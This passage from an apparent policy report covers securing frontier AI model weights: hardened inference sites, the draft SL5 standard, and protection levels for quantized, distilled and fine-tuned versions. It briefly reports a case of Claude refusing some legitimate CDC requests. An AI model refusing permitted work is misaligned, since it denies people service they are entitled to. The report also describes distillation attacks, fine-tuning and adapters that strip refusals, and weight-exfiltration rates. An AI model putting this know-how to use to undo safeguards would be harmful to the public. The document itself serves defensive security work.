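| When does the site answer? | Intermittently, with delays | Attacks that need a constant connection | Instant answers at any hour |
| What software and connections does it have? | Fixed software, no networking | Malicious updates, remote logins | Quick fixes and new features |
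| What equipment does it use? | Custom, special-purpose | Attacks on widely used products | Cheap standard parts |
| What may enter the building? | Restricted physical inputs | Smuggling in altered hardware | Fast repairs and expansion |
| Who works there? | As few people as possible | Bribing or planting staff | Help on hand when something breaks |

A diode can fit the "no networking" choice because it can carry messages in one fixed format without the general software computers use to find and log in to each other. Comer and Young concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose data center can improve its security only up to a point.

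### What formal verification can prove

RAND would use formal verification for the protocols that move data between zones. Formal verification produces a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program follows its specification for every possible input. Testing can't cover every input, because even a 100-byte message has about 10²⁴⁰ possible values.

A proof shows only that the program meets its specification. If the specification doesn't limit the length of an answer, a program that releases the entire weights file as one very long answer could still pass. The proof also covers only one version of the program, so engineers have to redo at least part of it after each change.

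Verification is also slow, so the verified parts must be small. According to Galois' *High Voltage*, verifying even a modest program often takes experts years. RAND is funding a project to find out whether AI can cut this to days or weeks. The companies Galois and Math, Inc. aim to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, a widely used program for encrypted connections. A program that only checks the format of messages could be about as short. The software that runs a large model is much longer, so a site would have to rely on zones and diodes to contain its flaws.

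### Following one request

RAND specifies the main parts of the site, but the route below is a reconstruction of how they could work together. Suppose an emergency agency asks a sensitive model to analyze malware that has shut down several hospitals.

1. **Gateway.** An ordinary server outside the site checks the agency's identity, converts the request to plain text in a fixed format and adds a ticket number.
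2. **Inbound diode.** The request crosses into the site, and the gateway sends it twice in case of errors.
3. **Intake zone.** A small, verified program checks the format and length. It discards anything that doesn't fit and passes the rest to the next zone over another one-way link.
4. **Inference zone.** The accelerators run the model on the request. This is the only zone that holds weights.
5. **Release zone.** Another verified program checks the answer's format and enforces the outbound limit.
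6. **Outbound diode.** The answer crosses to the gateway, which uses the ticket number to deliver it to the agency.

If the intake program discards a request, it can't send the reason back over the inbound link. The gateway has to wait for a timeout and then report an error to the agency.

Together, the two outer diodes carry data in both directions, so this site isn't strictly air-gapped. An attacker with a customer account can still send a harmful request and read the answer. But an intruder who takes over the gateway can't simply log in to the machines inside, because every message must fit the format the checking programs accept. The outbound diode can't block pieces of the weights while letting answers through, so the site still needs a cap on outgoing data.

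An assessor could check much of this design without seeing the weights. They could test the inbound diode by trying to send a signal out through it from inside the site, compare the fingerprints of the running programs with those of the verified versions, and trace every cable that enters the building.

### The limits RAND admits

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A national security agency may accept slow answers and few features in return for protection from foreign intelligence services. The intermittent service that Comer and Young chose suits emergency response less well, because crises are unpredictable. An emergency site would need spare capacity and a connection that is always ready.

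RAND says developers could build these sites today with proven technologies. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, but the new design gains much of its security by giving up functions that ordinary data centers provide. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so the cost and speed of a complete site remain uncertain.

Some of the components also need more work. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts where progress in AI security matters most. Confidential computing ranked fourth, a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth, and formal verification ninth.

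RAND's design protects a model only while it is serving requests. A thief who can steal the weights from the training cluster that produced them doesn't need to attack the hardened site. A developer would have to protect the training cluster, the backups and the delivery of the weights to the same standard.

### The draft SL5 standard and internal use

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues covers training as well as inference, but it is written for a developer's own staff. Its main use case is a company close to fully automating AI research. The SL5 network has no public-facing parts and no connections to outside networks.

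| | RAND's site | Draft SL5 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Inference | Training, inference and research |
| Main users | National security and emergency agencies | The developer's staff and research models |
| Connection to the outside | Limited, through one-way links | No outside network connections |
| When it could be ready | Buildable now, according to RAND | An option by 2028 or 2029 |

Read strictly, the draft's ban on outside connections would rule out a site that took requests from the internet through diodes, even though both designs aim for SL5.

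Offices on the SL5 network must meet the same physical standards as the data center. The draft calls for rooms with continuous walls, floors and ceilings, interlocking doors and no wireless devices. Machines that process the most sensitive weights also need shielded racks that weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion. Builders would struggle to add all this to an existing rented building, and the task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

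The draft's rules on incoming data would also make it hard to serve the public. Everything from outside, including prompts, must wait in a separate staging area while software screens it for hidden attacks on the model. People then review all or a sample of what the software flags. If customers sent 20 million requests a day and the software flagged 0.1 percent, reviewing all 20,000 flagged requests at five minutes each would take more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts. Thiergart and colleagues admit that even the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

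### Whether research could earn more than customers

A developer would lose less by giving up public customers if its most capable models created more value by doing research inside the company than by serving customers. Thiergart and colleagues expect this to happen. They cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor on its own.

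Evidence since then supports part of this expectation. In a July 2026 letter reported by IFP, a US think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research. They described the companies as close to fully automating that research. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly do or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Axios reported in August that Anthropic had no plan to release a stronger system called "Model 2", so at least one developer already keeps some of its best work in-house.

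Companies still serve the models they release from many data centers rather than a few hardened ones. Anthropic sold Claude Opus 4.6, its best model in February, directly and through three cloud companies. Downing estimates that most of Anthropic's computing budget goes to research and development, but that doesn't settle whether the best models could stay in a few data centers, because much of that research produces models to sell.

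If nearly all the computing that Anthropic did not use for customers went to research, the company spent about $1 billion a month on computing for research in the first half of 2026. If keeping a new model inside the company cost $500 million a month in lost sales, the model would have to help research roughly as much as a 50 percent increase in that budget to justify the loss. A model that automated most research might easily do so, but one that only made engineers somewhat faster probably would not.

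The claim about internal use is therefore a forecast about future models. It is a good reason for developers to prepare SL5 sites for internal use, but not yet a commercial reason to withdraw their current products from the general fleet.

### Anthropic's isolation prototype

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records how the company's plans for isolated systems changed over the year. One candidate project in February was a "mock secure research environment", a very small-scale trial of the company's main workflows under extreme security. The trial would simulate isolated networks, "green lines" for limited remote connections, and matching physical controls.

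In April the company selected the project and promised an inventory of the necessary components, with a first analysis of costs and timelines, by May 15. On May 5 it moved the deadline to September 30 to free resources for more general security improvements. It also said then that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

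On October 19, Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the substance of the goal with the prototype described earlier. It had studied the systems that would take longest to adapt for air-gapped operation and begun putting controls from its inventory into production. It had not focused on matching physical controls, "in favor of other work". It planned to deploy isolated inference systems "in the near future".

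The prototype shows that Anthropic can run at least some of its workloads under these restrictions, but the company hasn't published how much productivity it lost or said whether its isolated systems will serve customers or only staff. The missing physical controls matter a great deal against state attackers, who may be able to enter a building or recruit someone inside.

It makes sense to start with inference because fixed software disrupts it less than it disrupts research. Researchers change their programs constantly, whereas *CloakLM* notes that a model in service stays unchanged across millions of requests. The schedule is tight, though. If AI can automate large research teams in early 2027, the models that most need isolation could arrive before the sites meant to hold them.

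### Why distance matters little

Customers far from a hardened site would wait slightly longer for answers. A fiber path of 10,000 kilometers adds about 100 milliseconds per round trip. An answer of 500 tokens at 50 tokens per second takes 10 seconds to generate, so the round trip adds about 1 percent to the wait. Real cables take indirect routes, but even twice this delay would bother few people except in live voice conversations.

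AI agents exchange many more messages. If an agent calls outside tools 200 times in one task to search the web or test code, the distance adds 20 seconds in total. An intermittent design that exchanged messages with the outside only once a minute could add more than three hours. The site also has to screen the results of each call for hidden instructions. One solution is to let a less capable model outside the site do the small steps and consult the guarded model only on difficult decisions.

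### The larger costs

An outage at one site does more damage when a service runs from only a few. Losing one of three equal sites removes a third of capacity, so a developer needs 50 percent more accelerators than its normal load requires to keep serving everyone. With 20 sites, it needs about 5 percent more. Three sites running identical software may also fail together because of the same flaw. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm rivals, and a few well-known sites would be obvious targets.

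Repairs take longer when few people are allowed in. Suppose a site with 1,000 servers has 2.3 interruptions a day, the same rate per server as the Meta training cluster. If one failure in ten needs a technician, and a crew visits every three months, about 21 servers, or 2 percent, will be broken by the time it arrives. But each replica of the illustrative model uses four servers, so if the software can't regroup the working ones, up to 21 of the site's 250 replicas, or about 8 percent, could be out of service.

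Updates are also slow. Precision Federal's *On-prem LLM deployment for air-gapped federal environments* (2026), a contractor's account of its own work, describes choosing the model, serving software and hardware once and keeping them for months. If a developer finishes a new top model every 13 weeks and takes four weeks to install it at the hardened site, the site offers the newest model 69 percent of the time.

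Some protections have to be updated faster than that. If customers discover a way around a model's safeguards, the developer needs to block it within hours. To do this, it can put the filters that change most often in the gateway outside the site. But the gateway then has to read customers' requests unencrypted, which weakens the privacy that the hardened site was meant to provide.

Data residency laws require some customers to process their data in their own country, so those customers cannot use a model served only from data centers abroad. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* notes that AI workloads often use large amounts of sensitive data that may fall under US, state and global laws. The developer can offer these customers a weaker model locally or build a hardened site in their country, but building one in every such country would spread the most sensitive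 models across many locations, which this arrangement is meant to avoid.

### Which models belong there

These costs are too high for most models, so a developer would divide its models into tiers. Irregular associates SL4 and SL5 with models that have dangerous capabilities and would pose a significant risk if stolen. The draft SL5 standard also keeps lower-risk models outside the weight enclaves.

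| Tier | Models | Where they run | Who can use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened | Could automate AI research or greatly help with weapons or major cyberattacks, well beyond any open model | A few SL5 sites | Staff, governments, approved customers |
| General | Current commercial models below that threshold | The worldwide fleet, at SL3 or higher | Paying customers |
| Open-equivalent | Weaker than the best open models | Almost anywhere | Anyone |

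Developers may soon have a standard for each of the first two rows. In July, NIST (2026) held a workshop on AI data center security that included talks on the SL5 draft and a RAND standard for SL3.

Under the draft, the developer decides which models need SL5 protection. A company that could lose billions in sales has a strong incentive to rate a model just below the threshold. The developer should therefore write down the tests and pass marks before training ends, and have someone without a stake in sales confirm the result.

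### How much traffic the sites could carry

The required size of the hardened tier depends on how many users are approved and how heavily they use the model. If 100,000 approved users each generate 100,000 output tokens a day, they produce 10 billion tokens, or 1 percent of the illustrative fleet's daily trillion. If running agents raises each user's output to a million tokens a day, the share rises to 10 percent.

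The table starts from the fleet of 200,000 accelerators. It assumes that the guarded model needs three times as much computing per token as the average model, that three sites share the load with enough spare capacity to lose one, and that each accelerator draws 2 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Share of output tokens | Accelerators for the normal load | With spare capacity | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
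| 1% | 6,000 | 9,000 | 18 megawatts |
| 10% | 60,000 | 90,000 | 180 megawatts |
| 50% | 300,000 | 450,000 | 900 megawatts |

At 1 percent, each site would hold 3,000 accelerators, which could fit in a specialized building. At 10 percent, each would hold 30,000, and the sites together would send out 2 TB of answers, the size of the weights file, every five days, so the outbound limit would give much less warning. At 50 percent, the hardened sites would need more than twice as many accelerators as the whole current fleet. The arrangement can therefore protect a model for selected users but can't replace the general fleet for a developer's most popular product.

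To keep the guarded model's share of usage low, a developer can charge more for it, limit each customer's daily tokens, or have the gateway try a general model first and forward only the requests that the general model handles badly. Agents need the tightest limits, because a single user can run hundreds of them.

### When a model may move to the general fleet

A model shouldn't need hardened sites forever. The developer could release it to the general fleet under any of these conditions:

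- **Open models have caught up.** Anyone can download a model with the same dangerous abilities, so a thief would gain little.
- **The general fleet has improved.** Ordinary sites now meet the level that the model requires, and someone independent has tested them.
- **The danger has shrunk.** For example, software companies have fixed the kinds of flaws that the model was unusually good at finding.

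Neither strong demand nor a model's age by itself makes the model less dangerous. A model can also prove more dangerous than it seemed, because people find better ways to use it after release. The developer should therefore repeat its tests with the latest tools just before the move.

The longer the waiting time, the more the developer has to build. If a new model enters the hardened tier every three months and each stays for six months, the sites must run two models at once, or four if each stays for a year.

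Expanding to more data centers is hard to reverse. Once the weights have reached thousands of machines, the developer can shut down the replicas and disable the keys, but it can't prove that nobody took a copy. It can limit this risk by starting with a few regions where it has the most control and waiting several weeks before adding more.

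## Protecting compressed, distilled and fine-tuned versions

A developer usually serves versions derived from the model it trained. It rounds the weights to save memory, trains smaller models on the large model's answers, and adapts copies for customers and for its own tests. To set each version's security level, the developer has to assess how much dangerous capability it keeps, how easily someone could move it, and which safeguards it has lost.

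Capability should count most in setting a version's security level, because it determines what a thief could do with it. A smaller file may need different defenses, but its size doesn't make it less dangerous. Missing safeguards matter mainly for deciding who may use the version. A new version should keep the original model's security level until someone has tested it. This approach is consistent with RAND's suggestion that developers could protect potentially risky models by default before assessing them.

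### What rounding does to the weights

To make a quantized version, software divides the 16-bit weights into small blocks, gives each block a scale of evenly spaced values, and replaces every weight with the nearest value on that scale. An 8-bit scale has up to 256 values, and a 4-bit scale has up to 16.

Suppose the weights in one block lie between −0.8 and 0.7, and one of them is 0.337. With 4 bits, the available values are 0.1 apart, so the software stores 0.3, an error of 0.037. With 8 bits, they are 0.00625 apart, so it stores 0.3375, an error of 0.0005. A model adds up thousands of products at each step, so many of these errors cancel out. Better rounding methods also measure how rounding changes each layer's output and choose the values that change it least.

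*Towards Green AI* (2026), which tested small, older models such as Llama 2 7B, calls 8-bit rounding a reliable way to compress a model with minimal loss of accuracy. At 4 bits, the loss depended on the rounding method and the task, and was smaller for larger models.

*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models that write out their reasoning before answering. The table shows how two Qwen models' average scores changed on six tests of mathematics, science, programming and other reasoning. The ranges cover the different rounding methods.

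| Model | Score at 16 bits | Change at 4 bits | Change at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 72.5 | From +0.7 to −11.3 points | From −5.4 to −26.8 points |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 74.8 | From +2.5 to −0.7 points | From −0.1 to −10.4 points |

The 11.3-point loss came from the crudest method, which rounds each weight without checking the effect on the model's output. With the other methods, the smaller model lost at most 1.8 points at 4 bits. Each test had 100 questions or fewer, and a score of 75 percent on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the small gains and the smallest losses are probably noise.

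Other measurements at 4 bits are similar. In *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026), two common methods kept 96 and 97 percent of the original accuracy. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model scored 80.0 percent at 4 bits and 81.3 percent at 16 bits. Developers can avoid the loss by training a model to work with rounded numbers, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3. One such method, described in *ReQAT* (2026), matched or beat ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning on the same training budget.

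### Whether a quantized copy deserves the original's protection

These results support giving a 4-bit copy the same security level as the original. The models in the studies were far smaller than a frontier model, but larger models tolerate rounding better, so a frontier model would probably lose even less performance. None of the tests measured how well a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks.

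A developer should give a quantized copy a lower level of protection only if the copy still falls well short of the danger threshold after the developer's own staff have tried to restore its abilities. Losing two points of accuracy could take a model from just above the threshold to below it, but the tests are rarely precise enough to show that, and a thief could train the stolen copy further to recover some of the loss. A 3-bit copy might qualify if the rounding was crude, but with the best method, the larger Qwen model lost almost nothing even at 3 bits.

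Rounding can also make a model look weaker than it is. Lian and colleagues found that the 30-billion-parameter model wrote between 4 and 43 percent more reasoning at 4 bits than at 16, depending on the method. If a capability test cuts off reasoning at a fixed length, the quantized copy may fail problems it could have solved with more room. Testers should raise the limit for that copy, because a thief would not face one.

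Because a 4-bit copy is also quicker to steal, it needs a tighter outbound limit as well as the original's level.

### Distilled models

To distill a large model (the teacher), a developer has it answer many questions, then trains a smaller model (the student) to produce similar answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), frontier developers routinely distill their own models to offer customers cheaper versions. The student has its own weights, so its file contains none of the teacher's weights.

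A student model's teacher is a poor guide to how dangerous the student is. If every student were given its teacher's protection level, a small model that only sorts emails would need the same guards as the frontier model it was distilled from. Two students of one teacher can also differ considerably. In October 2026, Anthropic published results for students of its model Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a student trained on the teacher's full reasoning scored 80.4 percent, while training on summaries of that reasoning gave 71.8 percent. The training material therefore made a difference of 8.6 points, though without the student's score before distillation, these figures don't show how much it learned from the teacher.

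File size is also a poor guide to a model's capability. In the data engineering study, the 9-billion-parameter model at 4 bits took up about 6.5 GB and was smaller, faster and more accurate than a 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. A newer model with 27 billion parameters, Qwen 3.8, scored 93.3 percent on the same tasks. A rule that exempted every file under 20 GB from strict protection would exempt some capable models that had been compressed well.

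The developer therefore has to test what each student model can do. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits of distillation as very uneven, with massive gains possible in some areas. A student could be mediocre overall but excellent at finding software flaws, which an average score could hide. Testers should examine each dangerous ability separately and base the level of protection on the most dangerous result.

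Tests should also allow many attempts at each problem. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* finds that distillation especially extends the range of problems a student can solve when it gets several tries. A student that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts looks harmless in a single-attempt test, but it has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A thief can retry as often as necessary, particularly on tasks where software can check the result.

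The material used for distillation also needs protection. Thiergart and colleagues count a protected model's outputs among the critical assets in their draft SL5 standard, because someone could use them to distill the model. A training set of 10 billion tokens is about 40 GB of text. Under an outbound limit of 1 MB per second, an attacker could extract it in 11 hours, compared with 23 days for the 2 TB weights file. If the developer stores such a training set outside the guarded machines, it should restrict access to the data as it would to a student model trained on that data.

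### Copying abilities through the public interface

Anyone who can send a model enough requests can collect its answers and train a student model on them without access to the weights. Encryption, access controls and limits on outbound data don't prevent this, because the developer sends out the answers on purpose.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert, industrial-scale campaigns that often use networks of fraudulent accounts. Earlier in the year, the company accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 such accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which could easily pass for ordinary use.

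Anthropic's early evidence suggests that new defenses have cut the amount of data these campaigns collect by around 90 to 99 percent. According to 许, the company now restricts access to Claude's reasoning, blocks attempts to extract it, and charges for blocked requests. The blocking software wrongly stops fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests, but for a fleet that answers 2 billion requests a day, that could still mean up to 2 million mistakes.

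The estimate comes from the company that built the defenses, and a large campaign could still collect useful data from the remaining 1 to 10 percent. Hiding the full reasoning also has a limited effect, because a student model trained on summaries still reached 71.8 percent in Anthropic's test. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing this traffic. It urges other developers to take similar steps because otherwise attackers can switch to a less protected model.

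### Full copies and adapters

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further for a particular purpose, such as answering questions about a company's products. If the training changes all the weights, the result is another complete model. Fine-tuning the illustrative 4 TB model this way produces another 4 TB model, which needs at least the same protection.

A cheaper method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers, called an adapter. In a common design, the adapter for each matrix W consists of two narrow matrices, B and A, and the model uses their product as a correction:

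**adapted matrix = W + B × A**

If W has 16,000 rows and 16,000 columns, it contains 256 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 512,000 numbers, or 0.2 percent as many. An adapter of these proportions for the 4 TB model would take up about 8 GB.

An adapter contains only adjustments to a base model, so a thief can't run it without that model. It may still reveal something about the customer's training data, and a thief who has already stolen the base model could add the adapter to it. An adapter that removes refusals is more dangerous, because anyone allowed to load adapters onto a running model could use it to undo that model's safety training. The developer should therefore give each adapter two risk ratings, one for the file alone and one for the file combined with its base model.

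Adapters also reduce the number of full copies. If 1,000 customers each had a fully fine-tuned version, the developer would have to protect 4 petabytes of complete models. With adapters, it would store 8 TB of small files, and each replica could apply a different customer's adapter to the same base weights. But engineers sometimes merge an adapter into the base model to make it run faster. The merged file is a full copy, so the software that creates it should add it to the register at the base model's level.

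### Fine-tuning by customers

Some cloud platforms let customers fine-tune closed models without needing the weights. Customers can upload examples, let the platform run the training, and send requests to the finished version. HKU SPACE's *Exploring self-distilled reasoning for supervised fine-tuning with Amazon Nova*, a reposted guide, explains that Amazon offers this for its Nova 2 models.

A fine-tuning service creates more places where an attacker could reach the weights, because training jobs need direct access to them and customers' files arrive on the same machines. The platform should accept only data in a fixed format, never code, and process it with a training program that the customer can't change. The resulting adapter should stay in the platform's storage. Even if the customer owns it under the contract, downloading it serves little purpose without the base model.

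Customer fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, even when the training examples are harmless. The platform should test each new version with a standard set of dangerous requests before putting it into service, and compare its answers with the base model's. If the base model refuses 99 percent of the requests and the new version refuses 80 percent, the platform should hold the new version back. Filters provide a second safeguard, and because they run outside the model, customers shouldn't be able to turn them off by fine-tuning.

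### Versions without refusals

Developers also train internal versions that do not refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal hides from testers whether the model could have helped. A skilled thief gains little by stealing one of these versions instead of the released model, even though they may look like the most important files to protect. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that people can undo current methods for making models resist harmful changes in minutes, with just dozens of training examples.

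The greater danger is that someone misuses such a version without copying its weights. An employee with permission to send it requests could get detailed help with a weapon, and the answer would be too short for a limit on outbound data to stop. The developer should therefore restrict its use more tightly than that of the released model. Only named testers should have access, for a set period, and someone outside their team should review the logs. When the tests end, the developer should delete the version or destroy its encryption key.

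Some test versions are more capable than the original model. Testers may train a model on material about hacking or biology to find its hidden abilities. Such a version could give a thief abilities that the released model lacks, so it may need a higher security level and tighter rules on use.

### What developers' policies say

Developers' published policies are generally based on capability, which is the right basis for grading derived versions. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses capability levels for frontier models as its foundation. OpenAI tested its smaller model o4-mini against the same danger thresholds as the larger o3 and found that neither reached the "High" level. Thiergart and colleagues say a model needs SL5 protection if it passes thresholds set by the developer, so a quantized copy that still passes them would need it too.

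Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) has no specific rule for quantized, distilled or fine-tuned versions of a model. It lets the company analyze similar models together if it justifies the grouping, but does not define how similar they must be. A 4-bit copy could easily be grouped with its original, but a distilled model or a version without refusals might not qualify.

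The policy also leaves a gap for internal versions. Anthropic's risk reports must cover every publicly deployed model, but they must cover an internal model only if it poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier models did. An internal version without refusals mainly adds a risk of misuse, such as help with biological weapons, so the reports might not have to cover it.

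Anthropic does address such tools in its recommendations for the whole industry. Once AI can automate research, it says, developers should ensure that even malicious insiders with the highest access can't use their models to cause a catastrophe. They should account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public products, and for possible unauthorized changes to a model. But Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations on its own. In May 2025 it argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk from biological weapons, because that risk came from large numbers of people using unguarded models.

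A developer could close most of these gaps with a short written rule. Every derived version would start at its parent's protection level, only a capability test could justify lowering that level, and any training that removed refusals or added dangerous knowledge would trigger a new review.

### Five versions of one model

Suppose the illustrative model is a current commercial product that needs SL3. The developer makes four more versions, including a 30-billion-parameter student model.

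| Version | Size | Dangerous capability | Safeguards lost | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 16-bit | 4 TB | Well above the best open models | None | SL3 |
| 4-bit serving copy | 1 TB | Nearly the same | Probably none, but needs a check | SL3, with a tighter outbound limit |
| Distilled model, 8-bit | 30 GB | Below the best open models in every test | Depends on its own safety training | SL2 |
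| Customer adapter | 8 GB | None without the base model | Possibly some refusals | SL2 as a file, SL3 when loaded |
| Version without refusals | 4 TB | Same as the base model | All refusals | SL3, with strict limits on use |

The distilled model gets SL2 because a thief could download something more dangerous for free, though the developer still has a commercial reason to protect it. If it had beaten the best open models at finding software flaws, that result alone would have raised it to SL3. Limiting the outbound transfer rate would then help very little, since a thief could copy out 30 GB in about eight hours at 1 MB per second. The developer would need other measures, such as running the model in fewer places and using confidential computing, which is easier for a model that fits on one GPU.

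Raising security for the test version without refusals to SL4 would do little against a foreign intelligence agency, which could steal the released model from the SL3 fleet and remove the refusals itself. If testers had also trained the test version on hacking techniques, the agency could not get the same abilities as easily from the released model. SL4 would then be justified, and it would be affordable because a test version needs only one or two replicas.

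## Installing weights in government and customer-owned facilities

Some customers will use a closed model only on machines that they or their government control. To sell to them, a developer has to send its weights into a building where someone else decides who enters and what leaves.

### Why some customers won't send data out

Governments keep Secret and Top Secret data on networks with no link to the internet, so their analysts can't send it to an outside service. Banks also isolate sensitive systems this way, according to Google Cloud. Other customers have to keep data on site because of sovereignty rules, because they can't tolerate delay, or because they have too much data to move. Google Cloud says such customers could previously run only open models. Cost is another reason to run models on site, and NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its design for such sites lists less dependence on per-request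 charges among the benefits.

These customers have three main options, which give the developer different amounts of control.

| | Government region | Classified cloud | Customer's own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the machines | Cloud company | Cloud company's cleared staff | Customer or its contractor |
| Link to the internet | Usually | None | Sometimes |
| How updates arrive | Over the network | By controlled transfer onto the closed network | Over the network or on a drive |
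| What the developer can monitor | Whatever the contract allows | Little or nothing | Little or nothing |

A government region is a separate group of data centers that a cloud company reserves for public agencies. It resembles the rented machines described earlier but has stricter rules for staff. The other two options can leave the developer with no access at all.

### Deployments so far

In an early example, Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 in a cloud with no internet connection for US intelligence agencies, Bloomberg reported in May 2024. That November, Anthropic, Amazon and the software company Palantir announced that US defense and intelligence agencies could use Claude through Palantir's platform on Amazon's cloud, in an environment approved for Secret data.

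A lawsuit has since shown how little a developer may control in such an arrangement. Since March 2025, the US Department of War (the current administration's name for the Defense Department) has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic cannot see directly how the Department uses the model, and its limits on use exist only in the contract. Software gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic has no access to the scores.

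Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, runs an OpenAI model on its own supercomputer, Venado. OpenAI and Microsoft were to install o1 or a related reasoning model there under a January 2025 agreement, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 on a classified network shared with two other nuclear laboratories. The announcement came seven months after the agreement and three weeks after OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-5.

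Little is public about who holds the encryption keys for model weights at Los Alamos. The laboratory's Venado supercomputer pairs Nvidia accelerators with Nvidia CPUs, but Nvidia's confidential computing design requires an Intel or AMD CPU. Protection of the weights there therefore probably depends mainly on the laboratory's guards, network and staff.

Google sells Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud that customers can run in their own data centers. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reports that Google made its Gemini models generally available in August 2025 on the version with no outside connection. The Defense Department had already approved the system, including a separate air-gapped appliance, for Secret data, according to Palmer (2025). That approval concerns the safety of the government's data, so it doesn't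 show that the customer would be unable to copy Google's weights.

In April 2026, the cloud company Cirrascale began offering Gemini on the same system in its own data centers, with or without an outside connection (TechIntelPro's *Cirrascale Brings Gemini On-Premises via Google Distributed Cloud* (2026)). This puts a third company between Google and the customer. But Google supplies the model and much of the software it runs on, so it can build in protections that a developer renting someone else's system would have to negotiate for.

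### What the developer loses and what the site adds

At a disconnected site, the developer can't monitor for misuse, so the customer could, for example, distill the model without the developer knowing. One replica of the illustrative fleet produces 160 million tokens a day, so a customer could collect a training set of 10 billion tokens in about two months. On the public service, software might detect such a pattern.

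Corrections also take longer on closed networks. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude was refusing some of its legitimate requests because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic resolved this with its partners and the government. On a closed network, someone would have to carry in the new version, and the customer would test it before use. If updates arrive monthly, a flaw discovered at a random time remains unfixed for 15 days on average.

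The developer may also be unable to withdraw a model. It can send an instruction to delete the weights, but it can't see whether anyone followed it or whether a backup remains.

A classified site may have armed guards, staff who have passed government background checks, and no route in from the internet. A thief with a stolen password would still have to get into the building. Elsewhere, a slow network link limits how quickly weights can be copied out, but a person could carry a 1 TB copy out of a classified site on a drive small enough to hide in a pocket. The site therefore has to lock ports, search people at the exit and count every drive.

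Background checks reduce the risk from insiders but don't remove it. Edward Snowden had a security clearance when he copied large numbers of files from the US National Security Agency in 2013. A well-run classified site could protect weights from foreign spies better than a commercial data center, but leave the developer with few defenses against the customer.

### Nvidia's design for weights on a customer's hardware

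Nvidia has published a reference architecture that applies confidential computing to servers the customer owns. The developer supplies its serving software in a sealed virtual machine, along with the encrypted weights. The customer starts the virtual machine but can't log in to it.

| | Developer | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Contents of the sealed machine, rules for releasing the key | Servers, network, users, which logs to keep |
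| Can verify | That approved software on approved hardware requested the key | That the machine matches what both sides agreed, and where its traffic goes |
| Should not see | Requests, answers, the customer's records | Weights, keys, the model's inner workings |

The customer also has to trust software it can't freely inspect. NVIDIA says the two sides can agree on signed files, permitted network connections and logging rules without full access to each other's source code, though sensitive installations may still need a source review. The customer can then block every connection they haven't agreed on, which limits what the software could send back to a dishonest developer.

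Controlling the key is the most delicate part. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the developer loads the key and its release rules into a key manager on the customer's premises, where whoever administers the key manager could weaken the rules. A developer would want its own staff or an independent company to administer it, and would want the key stored in tamper-resistant hardware that never reveals it to administrators.

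Emergency repairs could also shut the model down. Under NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, the customer may restart or replace the sealed machine, but doing so never gives the customer the key. If a repair changes a component that attestation checks, the key manager will not release the key until someone reviews and registers the change. At an isolated site, that may mean waiting for a courier.

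### What happens when the link is cut

The effect of a lost connection depends on where the key service runs. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a version built with the security company Fortanix, which offers its key service either online or on the customer's premises.

| Event | Key service online | Key service on site |
|---|---|---|
| Link fails while the model is running | The model probably continues | The model continues |
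| Model restarts without a link | It can't get the key and stays off | It starts if the site's verification data is current |
| Verification data expires | New data arrives once the link returns | Staff must bring in new data |
| Developer disables the key | The next start fails | The order has to reach the site first |

An isolated site has to store in advance the data needed to check the accelerators' firmware. If that data expires, attestation fails and the model can't start.

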